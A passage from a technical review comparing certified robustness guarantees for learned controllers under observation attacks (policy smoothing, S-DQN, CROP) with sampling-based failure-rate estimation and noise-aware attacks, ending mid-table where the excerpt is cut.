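Suppose the designer of the GPS car from earlier had added the Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.5 metres, on purpose. Without an attacker, the car avoids the walls 95.4% of the time. For a shift of 0.8 metres, the probability of avoiding them is at least Φ(1.69 − 1.6) = 0.54, so the crash rate can't exceed 46%. The committed attacker's actual rate was 34.5%. It was lower because the car has a wall on each side, whereas in the worst case all the danger is on one side. The proof holds only if the attacker must act before the controller draws its noise. The attacker who saw the noise first caused a crash 68.9% of the time, well above the 46% limit.

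This argument also holds when the output is not a label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing can certify the expected value of any bounded function of the input, and a controller's return over an episode of fixed length is usually bounded.

### Why a control loop breaks the proof

Treating all the observations in an episode as one long input, and all the attacker's perturbations as one long shift, works if the attacker fixes every perturbation in advance. In a control loop, however, the attacker can watch what the controller does and learn something about the noise the controller has already drawn.

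Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode, simplified here. The attacker leaves the first observation alone and can tell from the controller's first action whether the noise in that observation was positive or negative. The attacker then shifts the second observation up if the first noise value was positive and down if it was negative. If the first noise value is plotted horizontally and the second vertically, the noise without an attack forms a round cloud. The attack moves the right half of the cloud up and the left half down. The two halves no longer form a round Gaussian cloud, so a formula that compares two such clouds with different centers does not apply.

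### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues proved that the same bound still holds for a whole episode. They call the method policy smoothing. Let h be 1 if the episode succeeds (for example, if the return exceeds a chosen threshold) and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that h = 1 when the controller adds its noise and nobody attacks. The attacker adds ε_t to the observation at time step t, with √(Σ‖ε_t‖²) ≤ B over the whole episode. The proof replaces this attacker with simpler ones that are at least as strong in the worst case, until the calculation becomes easy.

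The proof begins by removing any randomness in the attacker's own choices. At each point in an episode, at least one of the perturbations a random attacker might choose is no less harmful than their average. An attacker who always picks that one is deterministic and at least as strong.

The proof then compares the probability of each possible episode with and without the attack. This probability is a product of terms for the world, the controller and the offsets η_t, where η_t is the noise plus the perturbation. Once the offsets are fixed, the world and the controller behave the same way whether or not an attacker contributed to them. Their terms cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves

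exp(Σ (2η_t·ε_t − ‖ε_t‖²) / 2σ²).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, in the worst case, all the failures occur in the episodes where this ratio is highest. That set can have a very complicated shape when the attacker is adaptive.

The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma, the paper's main theoretical result, gets round this by merging perturbations from the end of the episode backwards. The attacker may as well spend the whole budget, so the size of the last perturbation is whatever the earlier ones left over. Because the noise spreads equally in all directions, only the size of a perturbation matters in the worst case. The last two perturbations, of sizes a and b, can therefore give way to a single one of size √(a² + b²) at the earlier step. Repeating this moves the entire budget into the first number of the first observation. Two Gaussians a distance B apart remain, as in the single decision, and so

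P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The lemma describes the worst game anyone could design, so it doesn't imply that real attackers should use their whole budget at the start. Kumar and colleagues give an example of such a game, which lasts a single step and rewards the controller only if the first number in its noisy observation falls below a threshold. The bound is exact for that game, so improving it requires some knowledge of the particular task.

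The table gives the guaranteed success rate for two controllers, which succeed in 99% and 90% of episodes without an attacker.

| Budget for the whole episode | p = 0.99 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| B = σ | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| B = 2σ | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| B = 3σ | 0.25 | 0.04 |

For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so the entry for B = 2σ is Φ(0.33) = 0.63. With more noise, the bound covers a larger budget, but p usually falls, so the designer has to balance the two.

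The guarantee against the attacker is proven, but it depends on p, which the tester can only estimate by running episodes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per certificate and a 95% confidence bound. Even if all 10,000 succeed, the tester can conclude only that p is at least 0.9997, which guarantees 92% success at B = 2σ and 67% at B = 3σ.

For tasks with a graded score, the same formula applies to the probability of exceeding each possible score. Adding up the resulting lower bounds over all scores gives a lower bound on the mean score. The tester needs a confidence bound that holds at every score simultaneously. With 10,000 episodes, the standard one (the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality) allows for an error of 1.4 percentage points at each score.

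### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two classic control problems and two Atari games. In Cartpole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. In Mountain Car, it must get a car to its destination within 999 steps. They shortened Pong to a single point, which typically takes about 100 steps, and ended Freeway after 250. The original Atari games are deterministic, so a controller could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, and attacks on its observations would have no effect. The researchers therefore used versions that randomly interfere with the controller's choice of moves.

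Kumar and colleagues report that in Cartpole and one-point Pong, the smoothed controller's guaranteed mean score was higher than an ordinary controller's score under an actual attack. A better attack would only widen this gap, because it would lower the ordinary controller's score without changing the guarantee. The paper doesn't report this advantage for Freeway or Mountain Car.

The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side reaches 21 points. Kumar and colleagues explain that the bound allows for a game in which any perturbation affects all later rewards. In Pong, little carries over between points except the paddles' positions and the ball's momentum, so a single perturbation can do only limited damage. To do the same damage in each of n rounds, an attacker needs √n times the budget for one round. A full game has between 21 and 41 rounds, so this factor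 is between 4.6 and 6.4. A fair guarantee for the full game would have to cover a B larger by the same factor, which would require proportionally larger noise than the controller can tolerate.

### The cost in ordinary performance

A controller's tolerance for noise therefore limits what smoothing can prove, and controllers trained without noise tolerate very little. Sun and colleagues added smoothing noise to four trained DQN controllers and measured their scores without any attack. They averaged the scores over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, on a scale where an ordinary DQN without noise scores 1.00. With noise, the ordinary DQN scored 0.42. The three controllers trained to resist attacks fell from 0.87–0.95 to 0.25–0.35, and all three lost every point in Pong.

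These results are a weaker objection to policy smoothing than they seem. Sun and colleagues describe earlier smoothed controllers as receiving noise only at test time and built their comparison controllers that way, but Kumar and colleagues also added noise during training. The collapse therefore occurred in controllers that had no chance to learn to cope with the noise.

Sun and colleagues propose two training methods to avoid it. S-DQN, for discrete actions, keeps an existing Q-network fixed and puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of it. The denoiser takes a noisy observation and is trained on two errors. The first is the mean squared difference between its output and the clean observation. The second is the ordinary DQN error, the difference between the current Q-value and the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value at the next step. The current Q-value is computed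 from a noisy observation and the next one from a clean observation, so the denoiser has a stable target. An S-DQN built on the ordinary DQN scored 0.99 without an attack.

S-PPO, for continuous actions, needs no denoiser. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that limits how much each update can change the controller. The controller acts on the median over noisy copies in both training and use, so each update directly improves the smoothed controller. Controllers trained with PPO were already less sensitive to noise. On two simulated walking tasks, an ordinary PPO controller's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.78 when noise was added at test time, and S-PPO scored 0.93.

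With S-DQN, Sun and colleagues also obtained useful bounds for full games of Pong. Their best controller had a guaranteed score of 20 out of 21 when B was 0.5σ, and 18 when B was 2.5σ. These are bounds on a percentile of the score, whereas Kumar and colleagues bounded the mean. If the percentile is the median, the guarantee at 2.5σ depends on the worst 0.6% of scores without an attacker. A controller that nearly always wins by a wide margin does well on this measure.

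There is less evidence for the bounds at larger budgets. Each bound comes from 1,000 episodes, so the worst 0.6% is about six of them. In RoadRunner, where σ was smaller, the largest budget was 5σ. A guarantee for the median at that budget would depend on episodes that occur about once in 3.5 million, and a sample of 1,000 can't establish how bad those are.

Added noise can still reduce performance too much, even with better training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains controllers that guide several agents to their destinations. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every controller compared. The researchers therefore deploy the controller without smoothing and report the certificate only as a check on how smoothly the controller responds to its inputs. This is a reasonable use of the certificate, but its guarantee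 doesn't apply to the deployed controller.

### Guarantees for each step

A certificate can also apply to one action at a time. Wu and colleagues, whose CROP controller averages Q-values over noisy copies, adapted the classifier's radius by rescaling each average to lie between 0 and 1:

r_t = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min))).

Q₁ and Q₂ are the averages for the best action and the runner-up, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest values the network can output. If the perturbation at time t is no larger than r_t, the action stays the same.

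The radius depends heavily on the assumed range of Q-values. In an example from Sun and colleagues with σ = 0.1 and 100 samples, average Q-values of 3 and −3 give a radius of 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if it is −10 to 10. CROP estimates the range from a finite set of states, and Sun and colleagues object that too narrow an estimate would overstate the radius. CROP addresses this by clipping every Q-value to the estimated range before averaging. The guarantee then holds for a controller that acts on the clipped values, though clipping may change which action it chooses.

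S-DQN avoids the problem by letting each noisy copy vote for one action. The share of votes always lies between 0 and 1, so the classifier's formula applies to it directly. However, the number of votes limits the radius. With 100 votes and Sun and colleagues' confidence margin of 0.122, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.116 at σ = 0.1. Their best S-DQN came close to this maximum, reaching 0.104 in Pong and 0.113 in Freeway. Using 10,000 votes would take a hundred times as much computation and raise the maximum to about 0.225, slightly less than double.

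Continuous actions nearly always change a little when the observation does, so there is no useful radius within which the action is guaranteed not to change. Sun and colleagues instead prove that the action stays within a range. For example, if the perturbation is as large as σ, S-PPO's median action stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the actions it would compute from noisy copies of the true observation.

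Because the attacker's budget renews at each step, per-step guarantees can be much stronger than whole-episode ones if they hold at every step. With σ = 0.1, protection against perturbations of 0.1 at each of 2,500 steps covers a combined size of 50σ, far beyond the whole-episode bounds in the table above. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, a single step without a guarantee can invalidate the certificate for the return, even if the action at that step hardly matters. The confidence levels also need adjusting, because a 5% chance of error at each of 2,500 steps gives no assurance about the whole episode.

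Wu and colleagues deal with unprotected steps by listing every action an attacker could cause at each step within a given per-step budget, following all the resulting branches and taking the lowest return. This search gives an absolute minimum, but it requires a deterministic environment, and the number of branches can grow very quickly. In Freeway, some of these minimums equalled the returns under PGD attacks, so neither the bound nor the attack could have been improved in those cases. In Pong, the search produced useful bounds only for small noise and small budgets.

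CROP also includes bounds based on noise over the whole episode. One uses the limit that smoothing places on how steeply the mean return can change. For a task scored 0 or 1, the guaranteed mean falls by about 0.8 × B/σ, so a controller with p = 0.99 would be guaranteed only 0.19 at B = σ, compared with 0.91 from policy smoothing. CROP's percentile bound is much tighter and has the same form as Kumar and colleagues' formula, but its proof treats the perturbations as a fixed sequence. Covering an attacker who reacts to earlier noise requires the adaptive lemma.

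### Guarantees for cautious objectives

A guaranteed mean can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises variation in the return R:

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0.

For small β, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Suppose one controller always earns 50 points, while another earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 50, but with β = −0.02, the steady controller has a value of 50 and the erratic one 28.

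The method extends ReCePS, a 2024 framework by Mu and colleagues. An attack changes the probabilities of different episodes, and the set of all distributions an attacker could produce is hard to search. ReCePS instead searches a larger set, which contains every distribution within a certain statistical distance of the one without an attack. The lowest value over the larger set is a valid lower bound, and finding it reduces to optimising over two numbers, using a sample of ordinary noisy episodes.

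How much the larger set weakens the guarantee depends on the distance measure. For budgets on the sum of absolute changes, Li and colleagues use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. At a budget of σ, this distance is at most 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.38, so a simple success rate of 0.99 would be guaranteed to stay above only 0.61. Policy smoothing guarantees 0.91 against the same attacker. Its Euclidean bound applies here because the Euclidean size of a perturbation never exceeds the sum of its absolute changes.

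Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the start of the episode. They cite Kumar and colleagues for this assumption, but in that paper it is the conclusion of a proof about attackers who may act at any step. The adaptive lemma can fill this gap in the argument for Euclidean budgets and budgets on the sum of absolute changes, but other norms need a separate proof.

In their experiments, cautious training often improved the certificates, even when the certificate measured only the mean. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the guaranteed values rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A simple maintenance problem suggests why. A machine wears out gradually, and the controller repairs it when the observed wear passes a threshold. Repair costs 2 units, or 5 if the machine reaches the worst condition first. A cautious controller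 sets a lower threshold, so it still repairs a badly worn machine that an attacker has made look less worn. A controller that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

### What the budget and the noise leave out

Most of these certificates cover only perturbations below a certain Euclidean size, and many realistic changes are very large by that measure. In an 84 by 84 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, turning a 10 by 10 patch from black to white has a Euclidean size of 10. A slight camera movement that shifts one full-height vertical black-and-white edge by one pixel has a size of √84, or about 9.2. With σ = 0.1, these changes are about 100σ and 92σ, far beyond any useful bound. Even the small pixel changes in ordinary attack tests can be too large. Changing every pixel by 0.05, the largest budget in Sun and colleagues' DQN attacks, has a Euclidean size of 4.2 in such an image,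 about 40 times S-DQN's best radius in Pong.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) likewise notes that smoothing guarantees cover additive perturbations. Supporters of certification can reply that subtle tampering is still worth ruling out, and that guarantees can assume other limits on the attacker. According to Li and colleagues, ReCePS can limit how many values an attacker changes rather than the size of the changes. This limit is closer to describing a patch, though a patch may cover hundreds of pixels. It helps little with a new viewpoint, which changes most of the image at once.

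A missing guarantee is not evidence that an attack would work. Wu and colleagues found controllers with the same score under attack but very different certificates. A low bound may reflect a fragile controller, too few samples, or a worst case that cannot occur in the task.

The controller must add the noise after the last point at which the attacker can interfere, and the attacker must not be able to predict it. Sensor noise usually meets neither condition reliably, and its distribution is rarely known exactly, so it can't replace the designer's noise in the proof.

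Sensor noise affects the guaranteed success rate through p. Kumar and colleagues allow observations to be random, so a tester can estimate p with ordinary sensor noise present, and the guarantee holds as long as conditions in use match those in the test. If fog or a worn sensor lowers p from 0.99 to 0.90, the guaranteed success rate at B = σ drops from 0.91 to 0.61, even though the attacker is no stronger.

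## The case for sampling expected disturbances and estimating the failure rate

Most controllers will never face an attacker, but all of them have imperfect sensors. Engineers who approve aircraft, cars and other safety-critical machines therefore want to know how often a controller will fail in ordinary use. A regulator can compare this failure rate directly with an accepted limit. A failure rate under attack is harder to compare because nobody knows how often attacks will happen.

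### Three questions about failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three tasks. Let x be the sequence of disturbances over one episode, with probability density p(x) under the tester's model. Let f(x) be the resulting sequence of states, and let ψ be the set of acceptable state sequences, such as those in which the car never touches a wall.

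- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) is outside ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all such x, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: calculate P_fail, the probability that f(x) is outside ψ when x comes from p.

For the GPS car with one metre of clearance and a receiver error of standard deviation 0.5 metres, finding an error of 3 metres completes the first task, although errors that large occur in only about two of every billion drives. Finding an error just over 1 metre completes the second, and the third gives a failure rate of 4.6%. An engineer looking for bugs may need only the first result, but someone deciding whether to allow the car on the road needs the failure rate.

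Sensor noise enters these definitions as part of x. In a simulation by Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, a car with a conventional rule-based controller approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. The disturbance at each time step consists of six numbers: four errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity, and two components of the pedestrian's acceleration. All six have independent Gaussian distributions, so the log density of an episode is a sum over time steps t and components j:

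log p(x) = constant − Σ x_{t,j}² / (2σ_j²).

One error of three standard deviations reduces the likelihood as much as nine errors of one standard deviation. If all the standard deviations are equal, the most likely failure is the sequence of errors with the smallest Euclidean norm that causes the controller to fail. An attacker with a Euclidean budget for the whole episode would look for the same sequence, so in this case the two approaches run the same search but draw different conclusions from the result. The most likely failure is only a single point, and a large region of individually less likely failures can contribute far more to the failure rate.

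### Counting failures

The simplest way to estimate P_fail is plain Monte Carlo sampling, in which the tester runs N independent episodes and divides the number of failures by N. The standard error is √(P_fail(1 − P_fail)/N), regardless of how many random numbers each episode uses. The tester doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the network, and the same procedure works for controllers that make their own random draws.

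The difficulty is the number of runs. If the true failure rate is P, the probability of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − P)^N. The 95% upper bound is the P at which this falls to 0.05:

(1 − P)^N = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,740 if one run fails. At five minutes per run on a physical robot, 3,000 runs take 250 hours. And 0.1% is not a demanding standard, since a warehouse whose robots perform 1,000 tasks a day would still have a failure every day.

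The runs must also be independent in every factor that varies, so 3,000 runs spread over ten camera positions provide only ten independent samples of viewpoint.

Measuring a small failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. For a standard error of 10% of the rate, N must be about 100/P_fail. Delecki and colleagues also simulated a lunar lander with a neural-network controller and noisy readings of its altitude, speed and rotation. Plain sampling produced a hard landing in about 3 of every 100,000 descents, so measuring the rate with that precision would take about 3.3 million descents.

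### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for it. The tester draws disturbances from another distribution q, called the proposal, and weights each failure by how much likelihood it has under p than under q. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, give the formula, which in the present notation is

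P_fail = E_{x~q}[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1{x causes a failure}] ≈ (1/N) Σ (p(x_i)/q(x_i)) · 1{x_i causes a failure}.

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The correction is exact as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose the GPS car gets a better receiver, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. A crash now requires an error of at least four standard deviations, which happens in 0.0063% of drives, or about one in 15,800. The tester draws errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so that 32% of the simulated drives end in a crash. The weight for an error of n metres is 4 exp(−7.5n²), which is 0.0022 at 1 metre and 0.00008 at 1.2 metres. Averaging the weights over all the drives, with safe drives counted as zero, again gives a crash rate of 0.0063%. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the crash rate takes about 1,750 drives with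 this method and 1.6 million with plain sampling.

A poor proposal can give a precise but wrong estimate. If the tester centres q on the right-hand wall and keeps the standard deviation at 0.25 metres, half the simulated drives crash on the right, but a crash on the left requires an error eight standard deviations from the new centre. In any realistic sample, the estimate is about half the true rate, and the results give no sign that the left-hand crashes are missing.

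Long episodes cause a different problem, because the weight of an episode is a product over all its random numbers. If the tester widens the noise by 20% in each of 300 independent readings, the mean squared weight rises from 1 to about 2.4 million, and a handful of episodes can dominate the average. Widening the noise everywhere is rarely practical, so q has to concentrate on the disturbances that lead to failure. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in proportion to their likelihood under p, but constructing it exactly requires knowing which disturbances cause failures.

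Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts failures and how uncertain each prediction is. They run the real system where the model is uncertain, at the predicted edges of failure regions, and inside those regions, then apply importance sampling to the model, which is much faster. In one artificial problem, plain sampling produced no estimate from 252,500 samples, while their method converged in fewer than 1,000. All three kinds of run mattered. In a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs, running the system only at the predicted edges gave a 94% error in the estimated failure rate, compared with 4% for the full method.

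The practical case was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an aircraft's approach. The developers used the method to supplement evidence for certification by the US aviation regulator. The search varied only two quantities, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Learning the failure regions would be much harder with hundreds of sensor errors per episode.

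### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. A second learned program chooses the disturbances step by step and tries to make the controller fail without using improbable ones. Researchers applied it to aircraft collision-avoidance systems in 2015 and to self-driving cars in 2018. Corso and colleagues describe a simple objective for this kind of search, in which the tester minimises

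c′(x) = c(x) if the episode succeeds, and −p(x) if it fails.

Here c(x) measures how safe the episode was, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The search first moves towards near misses. Once it finds a failure, only likelihood counts, so it looks for more probable ways to fail. In effect, the search is limited by how improbable the noise is, instead of by an attacker's fixed budget. Because the search selects the noise, the number of failures it finds does not estimate the failure rate.

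Delecki and colleagues object that such searches tend to settle on a single kind of failure. They instead draw many samples from p(x | failure), the distribution of disturbances given that the controller fails. Their sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses gradients to take long steps through the space of disturbances. A yes-or-no failure score gives it no direction, the same problem that a crash score causes for EOT. They therefore add a smooth term based on the episode's distance from failure, Δ:

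log N(Δ; 0, ε) + log p(x),

where N(Δ; 0, ε) is a Gaussian density with small variance ε. They also start several sampling chains from different disturbances, because one chain can get stuck among similar failures.

At the pedestrian crossing, 78% of the sampler's episodes ended in a collision, compared with 0.05% under plain sampling. For the lander, 16% ended in a hard landing, compared with 0.003%. The gain per second was smaller because computing gradients takes time. Delecki and colleagues report that the sampler found 5 to 10 times as many failures per second as plain sampling. It also found collisions that plain sampling missed, including some in which the car stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. A tester has to decide whether the specification should count those as failures.

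The lander's most likely failure shows why the timing of errors matters. At first, a small error makes the lander seem closer to the ground than it is. A larger error in the other direction then stops it from increasing thrust at a critical moment. A test that applied a constant altitude error would not produce this sequence.

This method requires a simulator that supports gradients. It describes how failures happen but doesn't directly give their total probability, so it complements an estimate of P_fail rather than replacing it.

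### Recent tests with noisy sensors

Published tests of learned controllers seldom estimate a failure probability. Most add noise at a few levels and report average performance. These tests are still informative, because controllers that perform similarly with clean sensors can perform very differently with noisy ones.

One of the most careful pre-deployment tests was for a controller at LIGO, the US observatory that detects gravitational waves with lasers and suspended mirrors. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a neural network to hold the mirrors at the right angle without adding vibration of its own. During training, they multiplied the simulated seismic noise by a random factor between 1 and 5. Before using the controller on the real instrument, they tested it in simulation with:

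- seismic noise multiplied by up to 10
- shifts of up to 20% in the system's resonant frequencies
- sudden steps and impulses
- short oscillating bursts modelled on glitches in the real instrument
- delays of up to 50 control steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

The controller then ran on the observatory for well over an hour in total and cut control noise between 10 and 30 hertz by a factor of more than 30.

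These scenarios deliberately went beyond training conditions, so they are closer to falsification than to estimating a failure rate, and the researchers give no pass or failure rates for them. The hardware trials can't supply a useful rate either. Even if the controller never lost control of the mirrors, one hour without a failure is compatible with up to three failures per hour, by the same reasoning as the 3/N rule. The noise model was more realistic than most, since Buchli and colleagues matched the strength of the noise at each frequency to measurements. But it was Gaussian and omitted the irregular part of seismic and acoustic noise, and the added bursts only partly make up for that omission. The listed scenarios also left the level of sensor noise unchanged.

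A controller for simulated fluid did much worse. Gallagher and Guglielmi (2026), in *Toward Goal-Agnostic Joint-Embedding Predictive Control of Partial Differential Equations*, built a system that adjusts the speed along the top edge of a square box of fluid to hold the fluid's kinetic energy at a target. With clean measurements, the energy was off by 2.7% on average. They added fresh Gaussian noise at every step, with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 15% of the recent size of the velocity signal, and ran ten random seeds at each level. The error rose to between 46% and 64%, which was worse than the 37.7% error from a constant setting that ignored the sensors.

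Gallagher and Guglielmi attribute the failure to the component that reads the energy from the network's internal representation, because they had fitted it only to clean data. When the same learned model had to match a target flow instead, its error rose from 0.022 to 0.082 at 15% noise, a substantial but much less severe increase. Removing measurements at a fixed 5% to 25% of the grid points also raised the energy error, to between 60% and 85%. The tests did not include sensor drift or a calibration error shared by the whole grid.

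In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) compared two camera-based controllers for a group of four simulated robots exploring a corridor. They trained one with the search algorithm CEM and the other with CMA-ES, then added Gaussian noise to every image and ran 100 episodes per condition. The table shows how many of the corridor's 22 sectors the robots visited on average.

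| Noise, as a share of the signal range | CEM controller | CMA-ES controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.38 | 19.44 |
| 5% | 20.61 | 18.65 |
| 10% | 20.66 | 15.58 |
| 15% | 19.97 | 9.81 |

The gap between the two controllers grew from one sector with clean images to ten at the highest noise level. Díez and Aznar explain that the CEM controller tends to drive forwards, which still works when the images are poor. The other controller turns more often, and noise increased its turning until some robots rotated on the spot.

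The ranking also depends on what counts as failure. Robots could normally recover from a collision. In a test with clean images where the researchers stopped each robot permanently at its first collision, the CEM controller visited 11.48 sectors and the more cautious CMA-ES controller visited 13.61. Díez and Aznar treat the pixel noise as a stand-in for changing light and partly blocked views, but it is a poor substitute because a shadow darkens many neighbouring pixels together and stays for many frames.

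In *HypEMBER*, Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of controller without noise and tested them on two simulated flow problems with Gaussian noise of up to 40% of the signal. Large drops in performance usually came between 10% and 30%. The team also varied the controllers' information about the physics. In one example, the HypeRL controller lost 15.5 points of reward to sensor noise alone, 14.1 to a wrong physical parameter alone and 36.5 to both. For another controller, SUNRISE, the combined loss was about the sum of the separate losses. The example uses a single starting condition, so it shows only that the combined loss can differ from that sum. Each trained controller had 20 evaluation episodes per setting, enough to reveal a collapse in average reward but not a rare failure, since even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

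### What independent noise leaves out

Independent noise is convenient to simulate but can be much too easy for a controller that combines several readings. Suppose the GPS car, with the original receiver error of 0.5 metres, steers by the average of 25 readings. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the car practically never hits a wall. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is

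0.5 × √((1 + 24 × 0.5)/25) = 0.36 metres,

and the car crashes in about 1 drive in 180. If all 25 readings share the same error, averaging achieves nothing and the crash rate returns to 4.6%. The noise in each individual reading has the same distribution in all three cases, so a tester who checked only the size of the errors could not tell them apart.

Structured errors can matter even more than sensor noise. The robot controller w²VLA, for example, coped with sensor noise but not with a displaced camera. The sampling method doesn't require Gaussian noise, so testers can also sample camera positions, drifts and shadows. But they have to think of each disturbance and estimate how often it occurs, and data on how often cameras get knocked are harder to find than a sensor's noise specification.

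### Small failure regions

Critics of random sampling also point out that it almost never finds failures that occupy a tiny part of the space of disturbances. For example, if a camera image has 84 by 84 pixels, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each, the noise in one image has a typical Euclidean size of 84σ. Suppose the controller chooses a disastrous action whenever the noise has a component of more than 5σ in one particular direction. Random noise does this in about 1 image in 3.5 million. An attacker who knows the direction can cause the same action in an otherwise clean image with a change only slightly larger than 5σ, about 6% of the size of the ordinary noise. The controller would most likely complete 3,000 runs of 300 images each without a failure, even though it is easy to attack.

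Supporters of sampling accept this but argue that a worst case with negligible probability may be a poor guide to risk. Moss and colleagues weight failures by how likely they are in operation, so that developers can concentrate on the ones aircraft will encounter. Protecting against improbable failures can also make common ones more frequent, as smoothing did for the path-finding controllers described earlier.

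The strength of this reply depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose controller A fails in 0.01% of ordinary episodes but in every episode with an attack, while controller B fails in 1% of ordinary episodes and 10% of attacked ones. A has the lower overall failure rate as long as attacks affect fewer than about 1.1% of episodes. That seems a safe assumption for a robot arm in a locked laboratory but a much less safe one for a public road, partly because a known weakness may attract attackers and raise the attack rate, which the calculation treats as fixed.

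Even without attackers, whether the failure rate is negligible depends on the tail of the noise distribution, where there are few data. When the receiver error had a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the GPS car crashed in 0.0063% of drives. If the true standard deviation is 0.30 metres, the rate is 0.086%, nearly 14 times as high. More simulations from the original model will not reveal this error, because every run draws its noise from the same wrong distribution. The tester can, however, use importance weights to recalculate the rate for a different noise distribution.

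## Does observation noise protect a controller, or only weaken the test?

An attack on a controller with noisy observations can fail for two reasons that the test score can't distinguish. The noise may have made harmful perturbations rarer or less reliable, or it may have stopped the attack from finding harmful perturbations that still exist.

Certificates prove that noise protects a controller against attacks with small budgets, but controllers under attack usually score well above the proved bound. Supporters of added noise see this gap as extra protection, while critics suspect it will shrink as attacks improve, as it did for the image classifiers of 2018.

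### An attack that stops at a tie

Kumar and colleagues faced this problem when they attacked their own smoothed controllers. Their attack, which used 128 noise draws, did much less damage than the certificate allowed. They suggest that acting on a single draw rather than on the average may have helped the controllers.

Suppose a controller chooses between a right and a wrong action, and let G be the wrong action's Q-value minus the right one's. Assume the noise makes G Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. A controller that acts on one draw picks the wrong action with probability Φ(μ/s). If it averages 128 draws, the probability becomes Φ(11.3 μ/s), because averaging divides the standard deviation by √128 ≈ 11.3.

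| Mean of G after the attack | Wrong action, one draw | Wrong action, average of 128 draws |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2s | 42% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2s | 58% | 99% |

Acting on one draw therefore helps against an attack that has pushed μ above zero, but hurts against one that has left μ just below zero. In the bottom row, it cuts the chance of a wrong action from 99% to 58%. The attack still works more than half the time, so if an attack barely works at all, the single draw can't be the whole reason.

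The attack's stopping rule may explain more, because the search ends as soon as the wrong action's average Q-value moves ahead. That is enough to change the action of a controller without noise, but it leaves a noisy controller in the middle row of the table, where it chooses the wrong action about half the time. Continuing the search until μ equals s would raise the chance of a wrong action to 84%. The attack also reused the same 128 noise vectors throughout each search, so the perturbation could fit those draws better than new ones.

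Experiments on image classifiers suggest that stopping early can make an attack much weaker. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks for deterministic classifiers, and most of its searches stop at the first misclassification. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* tested it on a classifier that randomly transforms its input. Accuracy was 85.5% under AutoAttack, even with EOT added, but 70.8% under a plain EOT attack that ran to the end. The researchers give early stopping as one reason. A perturbation that has worked once on a randomised system may not work again, so the search should continue until the perturbation works on most draws.

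Kumar and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that their controllers are protected beyond what the certificate guarantees, though a better attack might also have failed.

### An attack that accounts for the noise

Sun and colleagues designed their attack for controllers with added noise. It adds new noise at every step of the search and doesn't stop when the preferred action changes. They tested it on S-DQN, which cleans up many noisy copies of an image and chooses an action by a vote across them. With a budget of 0.05 per pixel at every time step, the attack cut the reward by 61.8% on average, compared with 23.6% for ordinary PGD.

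| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | PGD that accounts for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The average hides large differences between games. In Freeway, nearly all of the apparent robustness to PGD came from a poor attack. In Pong, the better attack failed too. Each score is a mean over only five episodes, but the gap in Freeway is far too large for the small sample to explain.

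Sun and colleagues also varied the amount of smoothing noise and repeated the noise-aware attack. At the same budget of 0.05, the scores were:

| Noise σ | Pong, attacked | Freeway, attacked | Freeway, no attack |
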